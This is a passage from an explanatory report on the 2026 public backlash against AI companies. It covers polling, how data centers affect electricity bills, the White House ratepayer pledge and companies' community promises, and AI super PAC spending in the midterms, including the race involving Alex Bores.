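Another explanation is that AI companies themselves frightened the public. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that it would automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, found it hard to think of another consumer product whose makers had so often warned that it might destroy civilization.

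In April 2026 Altman accused Anthropic, a competitor, of "fear-based marketing" after it limited a powerful new model to a few partners and Amodei again warned of an employment crisis. But The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) described both Altman and Amodei as having spent years talking publicly about human extinction and mass unemployment. Nolan also quoted a complaint from Roon, a social media account widely believed to belong to an OpenAI researcher, that the companies were using up public trust in AI "to win minor points against the others."

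Amodei denied in August that warnings about AI were the main cause of its unpopularity. He called the problem a "crisis of trust" that went back decades, in which people suspected companies, governments and the technology industry of looking for new ways to cheat them. Pew's results support him on trust, since two-thirds of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten weren't confident that companies would develop it responsibly. But decades-old distrust can't by itself explain why opinion got worse in 2026.

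The timing doesn't fit the warnings very well either. Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but 75 percent already expected this before 2025, so Amodei's warning in May 2025 can have added only a few points. It may have strengthened the fear among people who already had it, which Gallup's question wouldn't detect.

Layoff announcements may have done more damage than predictions, because they concern people who have already lost their jobs. Block and Snap both attributed large layoffs to AI. Yet in a February study that Angelo cites, the vast majority of about 6,000 executives had seen little effect from AI on their operations. If some companies blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, they made AI look more dangerous to workers than it was.

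Employees also noticed when companies told them one thing and investors another. In Axios' *Why CEOs' AI hype isn't landing with employees* (2026), the communications consultant Ethan McCarty described companies that promised investors "efficiency" and told their staff about "empowerment." The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was more direct, praising AI on Joe Rogan's podcast because it never gets sick or files complaints with human resources. CMSWire's *AI has a public relations emergency and it's getting worse* said this was unlikely to appeal to an unemployed graduate, but that AI would have an image problem even with perfect communication.

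### "Cave people"

At a data center conference in Washington in the spring, one executive said the industry faced "cave people" who opposed all development. That is a poor description of a group that includes 60 percent of heavy AI users. Rahul Vohra, whose company makes an AI email assistant, seemed unaware of the backlash. "We don't really see that," he told Axios in May.

Ernest Popescu heads the company behind the Indianapolis data center that Councilman Ron Gibson approved before someone shot at Gibson's door. He told the same Washington conference that there was "a disconnect between what we're saying and what is happening out there." In December, Fortune's *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (2025) had similarly argued that the promise of a tireless digital mind can seem irrelevant or threatening to people worried about rent or a sick relative.

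### How the message changed

In the spring, OpenAI mostly wanted to explain AI's benefits better and to propose ways of sharing them. Its April policy paper suggested a public wealth fund that would give all Americans a share of the growth from AI, stronger safety nets, and constant measurement of AI's effects on work. Lehane said in May that the industry had to be "a lot more calibrated" in arguing that AI was good for the country and the world.

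Around the beginning of July, Altman repeated in the Financial Times his call for an international body to govern AI safety. He argued that cooperation between countries would keep power from becoming too concentrated, and promised cures and "abundance on a scale the world has never known before." Platformer thought the proposal was sensible but imagined readers asking, "what benefits?" An international safety body also wouldn't lower household electricity bills.

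Wilkins (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly*, described new advertising campaigns in late July meant to win back the public, but thought they might be far too late. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that by September technology executives were paying for advertisements about the merits of data centers.

Paul Argenti, who studies corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, saw some promise in this approach. He told Axios in April that the first AI company to understand communication would win, and recalled an early Google advertisement in which a father wrote messages to his daughter. Such an advertisement shows an ordinary person benefiting from a product, which may persuade people more than a forecast of abundance.

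But on August 19, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *The new existential threat to AI* that AI chief executives and Republicans were already admitting in private that they couldn't find a compelling message to change opinion fast enough. OpenAI was trying to persuade state and local officials that data centers would help their economies. In May, Lehane had wanted to persuade the whole country that AI was good for it. In August, he told VandeHei and Allen that "all politics is local," and that companies had to listen to residents, answer their concerns about electricity and water, and make sure the community got a good deal.

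Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whom students booed in May, blamed AI's unpopularity on poor marketing. He said the industry "does a terrible job of marketing our benefits," according to TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*.

### Which messages people preferred

The December 2025 poll by Russell and colleagues included a comparison of messages about data centers. It gave voters the industry's usual argument, that the country should build more of them for the economy, for local jobs and to compete with China. It then measured that argument against two replies:

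- Build more data centers, but protect consumers and the environment and make technology companies pay their fair share. Voters preferred this to the industry's argument by 44 points.
- Slow or stop construction, because data centers raise costs, harm health and enrich billionaires. Voters preferred this by only 4 points.

If everyone had picked a side, the first reply would have beaten the industry's argument by 72 percent to 28, and the second by 52 to 48. With 1,000 voters, chance can't explain a difference that large. Only the first reply, which also allowed for more data centers, won by a wide margin. Most voters apparently objected more to paying for data centers than to building them.

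The poll has limits as a guide to persuasion. It measured which argument people preferred, not whether hearing one changed their minds. Measuring that would require showing different messages to randomly chosen groups and then asking everyone the same question about data centers. Navigator Research, which published the poll, is run by Democratic-leaning pollsters, who wrote all three statements. Voters were also split at the time on a data center in their own community, with 36 percent in favor and 32 percent against. By the following summer opponents far outnumbered supporters, and the second reply might have done better then.

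Almost half of the 6,300 people surveyed in 19 countries for CARMA's *Why your AI Messaging is losing its Audience* said they paid less attention to a message simply because it mentioned AI. CARMA may benefit from this finding because it sells media analysis to companies concerned about how their messages are received, and people don't always judge accurately what holds their attention.

### Communication or conduct

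Critics replied that people disliked what AI companies did, and that better communication wouldn't help. In *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz*, a July commentary, J.B. Branch (2026) listed companies that trained AI on other people's work without permission, fired the programmers who had helped build it, and told artists that machines would outdo them. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, mocked executives for thinking feel-good messages could fix public opinion.

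The New Republic compared OpenAI's proposals with its political activity. While the company was recommending a public wealth fund, its president, Greg Brockman, was giving millions to a super PAC that opposed state regulation of AI. OpenAI also supported, and Anthropic opposed, an Illinois bill that would shield AI developers from liability for large-scale harms. The magazine argued that companies should accept regulation even when it costs them money, and give communities a real say over data centers.

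These are fair criticisms, but few voters have probably heard of the Illinois bill, so it can't explain much of the public's anger. The critics' better evidence is that the people who use AI most oppose local data centers about as often as people who hadn't used it in the past month. These frequent users presumably know what the products can do already, so an advertisement about AI's benefits would teach them little.

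Amodei wrote that the most accurate complaint about AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. Meanwhile, people who had never used a chatbot could already end up paying for AI when they replaced their laptops. Platformer reported that AI data centers were taking most of the world's supply of memory and storage chips, and that Apple had raised the prices of MacBooks and iPads by as much as 25 percent.

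## What companies offered communities, and how they kept building

AI companies also responded to the backlash in 2026 by promising to pay for their data centers' electricity, replace the water they used, train local workers and give grants to towns. Some of these promises became contracts that a utility can enforce, but most were only public statements. The companies kept building, sometimes in communities that had refused them.

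### How a data center can raise other people's bills

When a utility builds power plants and lines for a data center, its other customers pay whatever share of the cost regulators don't assign to the data center.

Suppose a utility serves only a million households. Its plants and lines cost $1 billion a year, so each household pays $1,000. Then a data center opens that uses a quarter as much power as all the households together. Serving it costs another $400 million a year, half for plants and half for lines. The data center uses a fifth of the total power, so it pays a fifth of the $1.4 billion total cost, or $280 million. That is $120 million less than it costs to serve, so each household's bill rises to $1,120.

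Regulators can prevent this with a special tariff, a separate set of rates for very large customers. If the tariff charges the data center the full $400 million, households continue to pay $1,000.

The bigger danger is that the utility builds everything and the data center never opens. Households would then owe the whole $1.4 billion, or $1,400 each. To guard against this, some tariffs require minimum payments. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes one that Virginia regulators created in November 2025 for customers needing at least 25 megawatts. These customers must pay at least 85 percent of the contracted cost of lines and 60 percent of the cost of generation, even if they don't use the power. They must also sign up for at least 14 years and post collateral. In the example, the minimums come to $290 million,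 leaving households to cover $110 million.

| How the utility charges the data center | Household's yearly bill if it opens | If it never opens |
|---|---|---|
| Same rates as everyone else | $1,120 | $1,400 |
| Special tariff with Virginia's minimum payments | $1,000 | $1,110 |
| Special tariff with full payment guaranteed | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The numbers are invented, and real regulators could make a utility's shareholders absorb part of the loss. A guarantee also lasts only as long as the contract, which may be much shorter than the power plant's life.

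A data center can also lower bills. If it cost only $200 million a year to serve, its one-fifth share of the total would be $240 million, and each household's bill would fall to $960. In this example, bills would stay the same if the cost were $250 million. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) argues that rates should fall whenever sales grow faster than costs, but that some utilities try to lock in higher rates by combining new cost estimates with older, lower sales figures. Customers then pay as if the data center had added to costs but bought no power.

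A special tariff doesn't protect other customers from every cost. Where utilities buy power on a regional market, new demand from a data center raises the price for everyone, including people in other states. Customers can also end up paying for regional transmission lines that serve data centers. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania reports that customers in seven states on the PJM grid are covering $4.4 billion in transmission upgrades made for data centers between 2022 and 2024.

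By July 2026 few states had gone as far as Virginia. Ohio required large customers to reimburse the utility for all its construction costs. Texas made them pay for their grid connections in advance but rejected separate tariffs. Georgia's legislature considered but didn't pass a ban on passing data centers' costs to other customers, and California had only ordered a study. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) proposed the same rule for every customer using 100 megawatts or more, which makes sense because a large factory can need new power lines too.

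### The electricity pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House that President Trump had announced the week before. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five commitments:

- Build, bring or buy new power supply to meet their new demand, and pay its full cost.
- Pay for all the grid upgrades their data centers require.
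- Negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for power and equipment brought online for them even if they don't use it.
- Hire local people and train them.
- Help grid operators prevent shortages, by sharing backup generators "whenever possible."

If the companies kept all of these promises, households would be well protected. In the example, the company's payments for unused power would save each household $400 a year if the data center never opened. But the pledge has no penalties, deadlines or reporting requirements, and it doesn't define the "full cost" that companies must pay.

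Trump's accompanying proclamation, published by GovInfo, used stronger language, declaring that the companies "guarantee" their energy needs "will not increase household electricity costs." A household whose bill rose anyway would have no obvious way to enforce that guarantee and would struggle to prove that a data center was the cause.

On July 23 Trump extended the pledge to utilities, data center developers and states. According to *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (Boak and Daly, 2026), 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies had signed by then. The companies included 55 utilities and 27 developers. The Environmental Protection Agency hosted the event, and EPA (2026) claimed that the pledge would now cover 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. Adding utilities was sensible because they propose the rates, but state regulators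 must still approve those rates, and the pledge doesn't bind the regulators.

Lena Moffitt, who directs the climate group Evergreen Action, called the Ratepayer Protection Pledge "a voluntary pledge with no teeth" in the group's *Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge is No Substitute for Real Accountability* (2026). Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, told Boak and Daly that companies signing the pledge were opposing a California bill that would force them to keep it. His example is the best evidence that some signatories preferred the promise to remain voluntary, though they may have objected only to the bill's details.

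Supporters considered that an advantage. Juan Londoño, then at the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, praised a flexible arrangement that let each company decide whether to build power plants, pay for grid upgrades or negotiate rates. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) includes his statement along with those of the companies, most of which said that they already paid their own way or were committed to doing so.

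The pledge may still have some effect through state regulators. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) told companies that hadn't signed to expect regulators to use the pledge as a benchmark when dividing costs. A signatory that argued for cheaper rates would have to explain why it was asking other customers to pay. Klaus and MacCarthy, writing for the Brookings Institution, think that the pledge makes it easier for politicians to protect ratepayers while supporting AI, but that only states can turn it into enforceable rules. Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Klaus and MacCarthy's call for enforcement goes further than those donors' own promises, so the funding doesn't seem to have softened it much.

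### What each company promised

The most detailed plan was Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), published in January, two months before the pledge. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) followed the same month and promised a separate plan for every site in Stargate, the company's data center program. Corio (2026) set out Google's commitments in *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* on the day of the signing, and Amazon published its own that day. Meta (2026) described its policies in March, and Google made five further commitments on water. Anthropic wasn't one of the seven original signatories but made similar promises independently.

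| Company | Power | Water | Jobs and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Ask regulators for rates high enough to cover its costs | Replenish more than it withdraws | Apprenticeships with building trades unions |
| OpenAI | Fund the generation and grid upgrades its sites need | Closed-loop or low-water cooling | Training academies near its sites |
| Anthropic | Pay for all grid upgrades and cover price increases caused by its demand | Water-efficient cooling | Hundreds of permanent jobs |
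| Google | Pay for all its power and any infrastructure its growth requires | Replenish water and limit local effects | Training for electricians |
| Amazon | Pay its full costs, including new generation | Minimize consumption | Workforce programs |
| Meta | Pay for its energy and the grid infrastructure that serves it | Restore more than it consumes by 2030 | Training with colleges and contractors |

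Anthropic made the broadest promise on power. It offered to have experts estimate how much its demand raises market prices and to cover the increase until new power plants are running. But the offer applied only to data centers it develops with partners. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, it was still "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices.

Microsoft's plan was the only one of the six that included a promise not to ask towns for lower property taxes. Local schools and hospitals depend on that revenue. The promise doesn't mention state sales tax exemptions.

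Promises about water are harder to judge, because a company can restore water in a place where it doesn't help the people who are short of it. Microsoft promised to return water to the same district it came from, and counts both repairing leaks in city pipes and restoring wetlands toward that promise. A repaired leak helps a town immediately, but a restored wetland may take years to refill an aquifer. Google points out that American data centers consume less than 1 percent of the water Americans put on their lawns. That comparison is useful for judging national water use, but it doesn't address the shortage in a town whose wells are low.

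Data centers take many workers to build and few to run. Microsoft had more than 1,300 tradespeople building in Washington State, and expected about 650 employees and contractors to work across all its finished facilities there by the end of 2027. In June, Meta announced a free academy to train welders, electricians and other tradespeople in Louisiana, Ohio, Indiana and Texas. Axios' *Meta launches $115 million data center job guarantee* (2026) reported that Meta would pair graduates with one of its contractors on a construction site. The program would also help with Meta's own shortage of workers.

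### Contracts and statements of intent

A contract with a utility is much stronger than any of these announcements because it specifies payments the utility can sue to collect. Amazon describes long-term agreements that include minimum charges and financial guarantees. Indiana regulators approved one with the utility NIPSCO. Amazon expects it to save other customers about $1 billion over 15 years, or roughly $67 million a year.

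Some arrangements weren't final when companies announced them. In February, Kobor (2026) said in *Google is coming to Minnesota and advancing clean energy goals* that Google would pay all the costs of electric service for a new data center in Pine Island, under a contract with Xcel Energy. But state regulators still had to approve the deal (Trellis, 2026). OpenAI's plan for Wisconsin also relied on a "proposed" electricity rate.

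Companies can also abandon voluntary commitments when they become inconvenient. Meta joined RE100, a group of companies committed to using only renewable electricity, in 2014. By July 2026 it had withdrawn because it no longer met the criteria, according to The Next Web's *Meta is giving $1bn to data centre towns*. It had committed to ten natural gas plants for Hyperion, its huge campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Those plants fit the electricity pledge, which calls for new power but doesn't require it to be clean.

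### Meta's billion-dollar fund

On August 10, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg announced a $1 billion Future Is for Everyone Fund in a 6,500-word letter about AI. The money is for communities where Meta owns, operates or is developing data centers. Alabama Political Reporter's *Meta launches $1 billion fund supporting data center communities* (2026) named Montgomery as one of these communities and listed schools, teachers, first responders, and energy and water infrastructure among the possible uses. Mirror Indy reported that Lebanon and Jeffersonville, Indiana, were also set to receive money.

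Meta didn't say how many communities would share the $1 billion fund or how long it would take to spend it. The fund would provide $500 million a year if spent over two years, but $50 million a year if spent over 20. The Next Web also found nothing about who would choose the projects, who would audit the spending, or whether a town that refused a data center could still qualify. It calculated that the fund equals about 1.7 percent of one year of Meta's profit.

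The $1 billion fund is still more than ten times the $94 million in direct funding that Meta (2026) said in March it had given to data center communities worldwide. A person familiar with the plan told Business Insider that the fund came on top of what Meta already spent on construction, staff and taxes.

### What some communities gained

To show that data centers help towns, Zuckerberg cited the $50,000 bonus that teachers in Richland Parish received in 2026, up from $10,000 the year before. The bonuses came from a local sales tax that the parish created in 1968, not from a Meta grant. The Next Web, drawing on a Louisiana newspaper, reported that Meta's first sales tax payment was $22.4 million, more than the parish normally collected in a year. About half went to the school board.

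The tax applies to construction spending, so the windfall should end when construction does, currently expected in 2030. One-time bonuses are a fairly prudent way to spend it, because a parish that treated it as permanent income would soon face a shortfall.

Other residents bore some of the costs. The median home price in the parish rose from about $105,000 in November 2024 to roughly $295,000 in May 2026. A teacher who already owned a house gained from both the bonus and the higher price. A renter with no connection to the schools or the building site may have been priced out.

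Communities that have had data centers for years are better evidence of lasting gains. Loudoun County, Virginia, in the world's largest data center market, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in taxes from the industry, much of it on the computers inside the buildings. Owners replace those computers regularly, so the revenue continues after construction ends.

Microsoft opened its first data center in Quincy, Washington, in 2008 and has since built more than 20 in the area. Microsoft reported in its January plan that county property tax revenue rose from about $60 million to more than $180 million over two decades, and that Quincy's poverty rate fell from 29.4 percent in 2013 to 13.1 percent in 2023. The town also opened a new medical center. Microsoft credits its data centers for much of this, but poverty also fell nationally over that decade. Inflation accounts for only part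 of the rise in tax revenue.

### OpenAI in southern Ohio

OpenAI made its largest local offer in Pike County, Ohio, where the developer SB Energy plans a data center campus on and around a former uranium plant. On August 17, OpenAI (2026) announced it would lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there. It promised a $40 million community fund, matching an earlier $40 million from SB Energy. It expected the project to create 35,000 construction jobs by 2032 and 2,500 long-term jobs.

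OpenAI valued its package at more than $160 million, but $84 million of that was credits for Codex, its own programming tool, which about 844,000 Ohio students could receive in $100 shares. OpenAI can supply the credits for less than their face value, some students won't use them, and others may become paying customers. The two community funds are more useful to Pike County because residents can direct them toward schools, housing or health care.

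OpenAI promised an annual public report on local hiring, water, energy and community spending, which would let outsiders compare results with promises. It also planned to write an Ohio Community Compact with residents to turn its principles into specific measures. This fit the local approach that OpenAI's Chris Lehane was recommending that week. In August, the compact was still at the planning stage.

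SB Energy will own the data center and has agreed to pay for the grid upgrades and transmission lines, which is the promise that matters most to ratepayers. OpenAI pays only for capacity that is finished and ready to lease. If the project stopped halfway, residents would depend on SB Energy's contracts with the utility and on Ohio's rule about construction costs.

### Building after a refusal

In September 2025, the elected board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data center. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled the following month and let the project proceed in return for conditions and payments for local needs. Fortune, which attributed the vote to residents rather than the board, reported that construction on the $16 billion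 project began weeks after the vote.

Settling may have been reasonable for the township. A long lawsuit is a minor expense for the developer of a $16 billion project but a serious one for a small local government. If the township had lost, a judge might have allowed the data center without the conditions the township had negotiated. But residents who had watched their board say no could fairly conclude that its refusal had little effect.

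The campus is for OpenAI, which cites it as an example of being a good neighbor. OpenAI says the utility DTE will supply the campus from existing resources and the project will pay for new battery storage. It said the arrangement was "designed to help ensure" that other customers' supply and rates would not be affected. OpenAI published this before it signed the White House pledge, which calls for new power supply. Batteries can help at peak hours, but they don't generate electricity.

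TechRadar reported in August 2026 that more developers were suing over local refusals and had begun to win. In June, Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch said in *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) that he expected more fights to move into court as opponents hired lawyers too. Opponents in Festus had already sued their city in April. Lawsuits favor the side that can wait longer, usually the developer, though a developer whose customer needs computing power soon may also be in a hurry.

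Confidentiality agreements help developers earlier in the process. Some officials in Richland Parish signed them while negotiating with Meta. Companies have a legitimate reason for secrecy when they buy land, since sellers raise their prices if they know who the buyer is. But secrecy prevents residents from comparing tax breaks with promised benefits until the deal is nearly done. It also undermines the companies' promises to listen to communities, and it became one of the main complaints in Festus.

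Other developers give up on a site. Natelli Investments withdrew its applications for a 190-acre, 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and petitions, though it blamed changes to zoning rules. Fortune's May article called a blocked permit "a routing problem, not a stop sign" for the largest companies, because they can build elsewhere. They also have strong financial reasons to do so. VandeHei and Allen cited a Financial Times count of nearly $1.5 trillion in purchase commitments by six large cloud companies, much of it for AI infrastructure, and a similar amount in lease obligations.

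### Whether the offers worked

The evidence on whether data centers raise electricity bills is mixed, partly because the two sides count different costs. Amazon commissioned the consulting firm E3 to study whether other customers subsidize its data centers. Amazon reported that it fully paid its electricity costs and that its data centers could produce surplus revenue for utilities to spend on the grid. Power Magazine's *Amazon Data Centers Aren’t Raising Your Electric Bills* covered the study and later added a note about its scope and methods. Even if E3 was right, its findings apply only to Amazon. A data center can also pay its utility in full while its demand raises market prices across the region.

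Forecasts don't settle the question either. Boak and Daly cited an estimate by the consulting firm ICF that monthly bills could rise 15 to 40 percent by 2030. Klaus and MacCarthy cite the same range but add the condition that regulators adopt no new tariffs. The estimate is therefore a reason to adopt new tariffs, but it doesn't predict what would happen to bills under them.

Compliance is difficult to check because the pledge requires no reports. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon executive, said the company spent $1.8 billion in 2025 on grid equipment, network upgrades and water utility improvements, according to the Lexington Institute's *Shannon Kellogg Full Transcript 7.31.26* (2026). But nobody can tell whether that means Amazon paid its full share without knowing what its data centers cost the grid.

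The offers didn't visibly increase public support. When the companies signed the pledge in March, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio said it "solves the problem the people were worried about." By August, his party considered data centers his biggest weakness. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centers was still rising that summer, after most of the companies had made their promises. The Next Web counted more than 500 local governments that had restricted or banned new data centers by August, with over 150 of the bans adopted in July.

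These figures can't prove that the offers failed, because opposition might have risen even faster without them. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, knew what they were getting, so their decision is a more direct test. OpenAI's partners, who were building a data center campus there, had promised at least $175 million for local infrastructure and water restoration in Wisconsin. Residents still voted overwhelmingly in April to restrict future projects, though some may have been content with the first data center and not wanted another.

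Virginia has more experience with data centers and their tax revenue than any other state, but the revenue evidently didn't stop voters from becoming less comfortable with new ones. Klaus and MacCarthy report that the share of Virginia voters who said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026.

Paying for electricity addresses only one of the complaints that opponents gave Gallup, and Klaus and MacCarthy doubt that solving it would turn opposition into support. Voters in the December 2025 message test liked the idea of making technology companies pay their share. But a voter can like that policy without trusting a company to carry it out, especially if its pledge is unenforceable.

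## Election spending by the AI industry

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. One network, whose donors include OpenAI's president, supported candidates who want light regulation. A rival network, with money from Anthropic, supported candidates who want stronger safeguards. The total comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, cited in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026).

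The sum was less than 1 percent of spending on political advertising in the election, which *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) put at more than $11 billion by early November. But more than a quarter of the sum went to a single House primary in New York.

### The donors

| Network | Largest known donors | What it wants | Arm for Democrats | Arm for Republicans |
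|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Greg and Anna Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state AI laws | Think Big | American Mission |
| Public First | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without them | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Defending Our Values PAC |

Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz started Leading the Future in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that they planned to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians in both parties. The group later said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to a CNBC report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But NOTUS reported that the group's filing with the Federal Election Commission showed only $50.3 million, nearly all of it from Brockman, his wife Anna, Marc Andreessen and Ben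 Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each. The group's figure probably included pledges. By November 2026, the filings showed $125 million in contributions from the Brockmans, the firm and its founders, according to Koltai.

Brockman made these donations personally, and they are a poor guide to OpenAI's policy. By June the company supported some tougher state rules and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

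Public First's funding is harder to trace because much of it passes through a nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February and has given $40 million in all. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU, 2026). In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That money can still help campaigns indirectly, by paying for the nonprofit's other work and freeing other donations for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million himself.

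By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group's organizers attributed the donations to a reaction against the industry's attacks on candidates who favor regulation.

Meta put its money into state politics. It funded super PACs in Texas and California and joined Google in backing another, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). In August, Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) described heavy spending by super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate. The $79 million total excludes this money because it covers only Congress. State races were a sensible target for a company worried about regulation, since Congress had passed no law to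 override the states.

The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center used a broader measure in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), counting more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. This total doesn't conflict with the $79 million, because groups can save donations instead of spending them on advocacy. Neither total includes most of the more than $400 million that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, gave to political causes of all kinds.

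According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, groups that favor regulation had outspent their opponents by late June, nearly $28 million to $22 million, a lead they owed to one candidate.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires major AI developers to report dangerous incidents. In 2026 he ran for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. In November 2025 Leading the Future promised to stop him and to "aggressively oppose" other politicians who did what he had done.

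In an early advertisement about immigration, Think Big claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology that the data company Palantir sold to ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores called the claims false and defamatory and sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Think Big refused to back down, according to City & State (2026). Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a donor to Leading the Future, so his money was helping to pay for attacks on Bores over his work with Palantir.

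Public First and other groups defended Bores. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five advertisements in one commercial break during a televised debate were about him. In one, Think Big said he was "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The other two supported him, including one in which a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC designed to destroy him.

Sledge counts $21.3 million spent by the two main networks to support or oppose Bores, including about $8 million from Leading the Future. Rogelberg's total of $27 million also includes spending by smaller groups that supported Bores. By either count, most of the AI money in the race backed Bores, who lost.

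Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won the June 23 primary with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came a close second in a field of five. Lasher had no large AI donor, but former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million into supporting him. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on data centers, which Bores did not support. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat one supporter of AI regulation and got another who was arguably worse for the industry. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had just hired, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that the group should have backed Bores. The group's election-night statement didn't mention Bores.

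The race turned out to be a poor test of opinion on AI, because voters who wanted AI regulation could choose either of the leading candidates. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* had called it one of the purest such tests that year.

Both sides then argued about the effect of the spending. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which favors regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the reaction to them lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory." Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, replied that "you only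 need to spin when you don't succeed."

Calvin may be right that the attacks helped Bores. But Bores's supporters also spent more than twice as much as his attackers, and $18 million of favorable advertising could by itself raise an unknown assemblyman's standing.

### What the advertisements said

Most of the networks' advertisements didn't mention AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that both networks ran ads for and against President Trump, depending on the audience. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA." In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior." Leading the Future funded both. Public First's arms did the same in Texas with a Republican, Carlos De La Cruz, and a Democrat, Colin Allred.

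Voters would also have had trouble guessing from the names that Jobs and Democracy PAC or Defending Our Values PAC had anything to do with AI, as the Texas Tribune (2026) pointed out. A New Yorker who saw the advertisement about Bores and ICE would not have learned why the group opposed him.

Advertising about immigration instead of AI makes sense if the main audience is politicians. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians." Leading the Future signaled that it would target anyone who pushed for AI rules without consulting the industry, and Public First signaled that it would help them. An advertisement about immigration sends these signals as well as one about AI, and probably better, because few voters choose a candidate based on AI.

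Some smaller groups took the opposite approach and criticized candidates over AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, attacked candidates of both parties over their AI positions in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, criticized Republicans' records on AI in four states.

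Guardrails Alliance also commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that candidate. The group had an interest in that result, and people often say a single fact would change their vote when party loyalty would decide it. But even a much smaller effect would give a super PAC a good reason not to mention AI in its advertisements.

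### Why spending fell in the general election

The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, though its network had reported $34 million in cash. Public First had spent $1.1 million, all of it in the previous few days. Sledge calculated that 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

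Leading the Future put $2.3 million of its $7.4 million, or about 31 percent, into competitive races, and only because it was backing Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. It ended up spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." Some evidence supports this. In June a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that another attack like the one on Bores was unlikely, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

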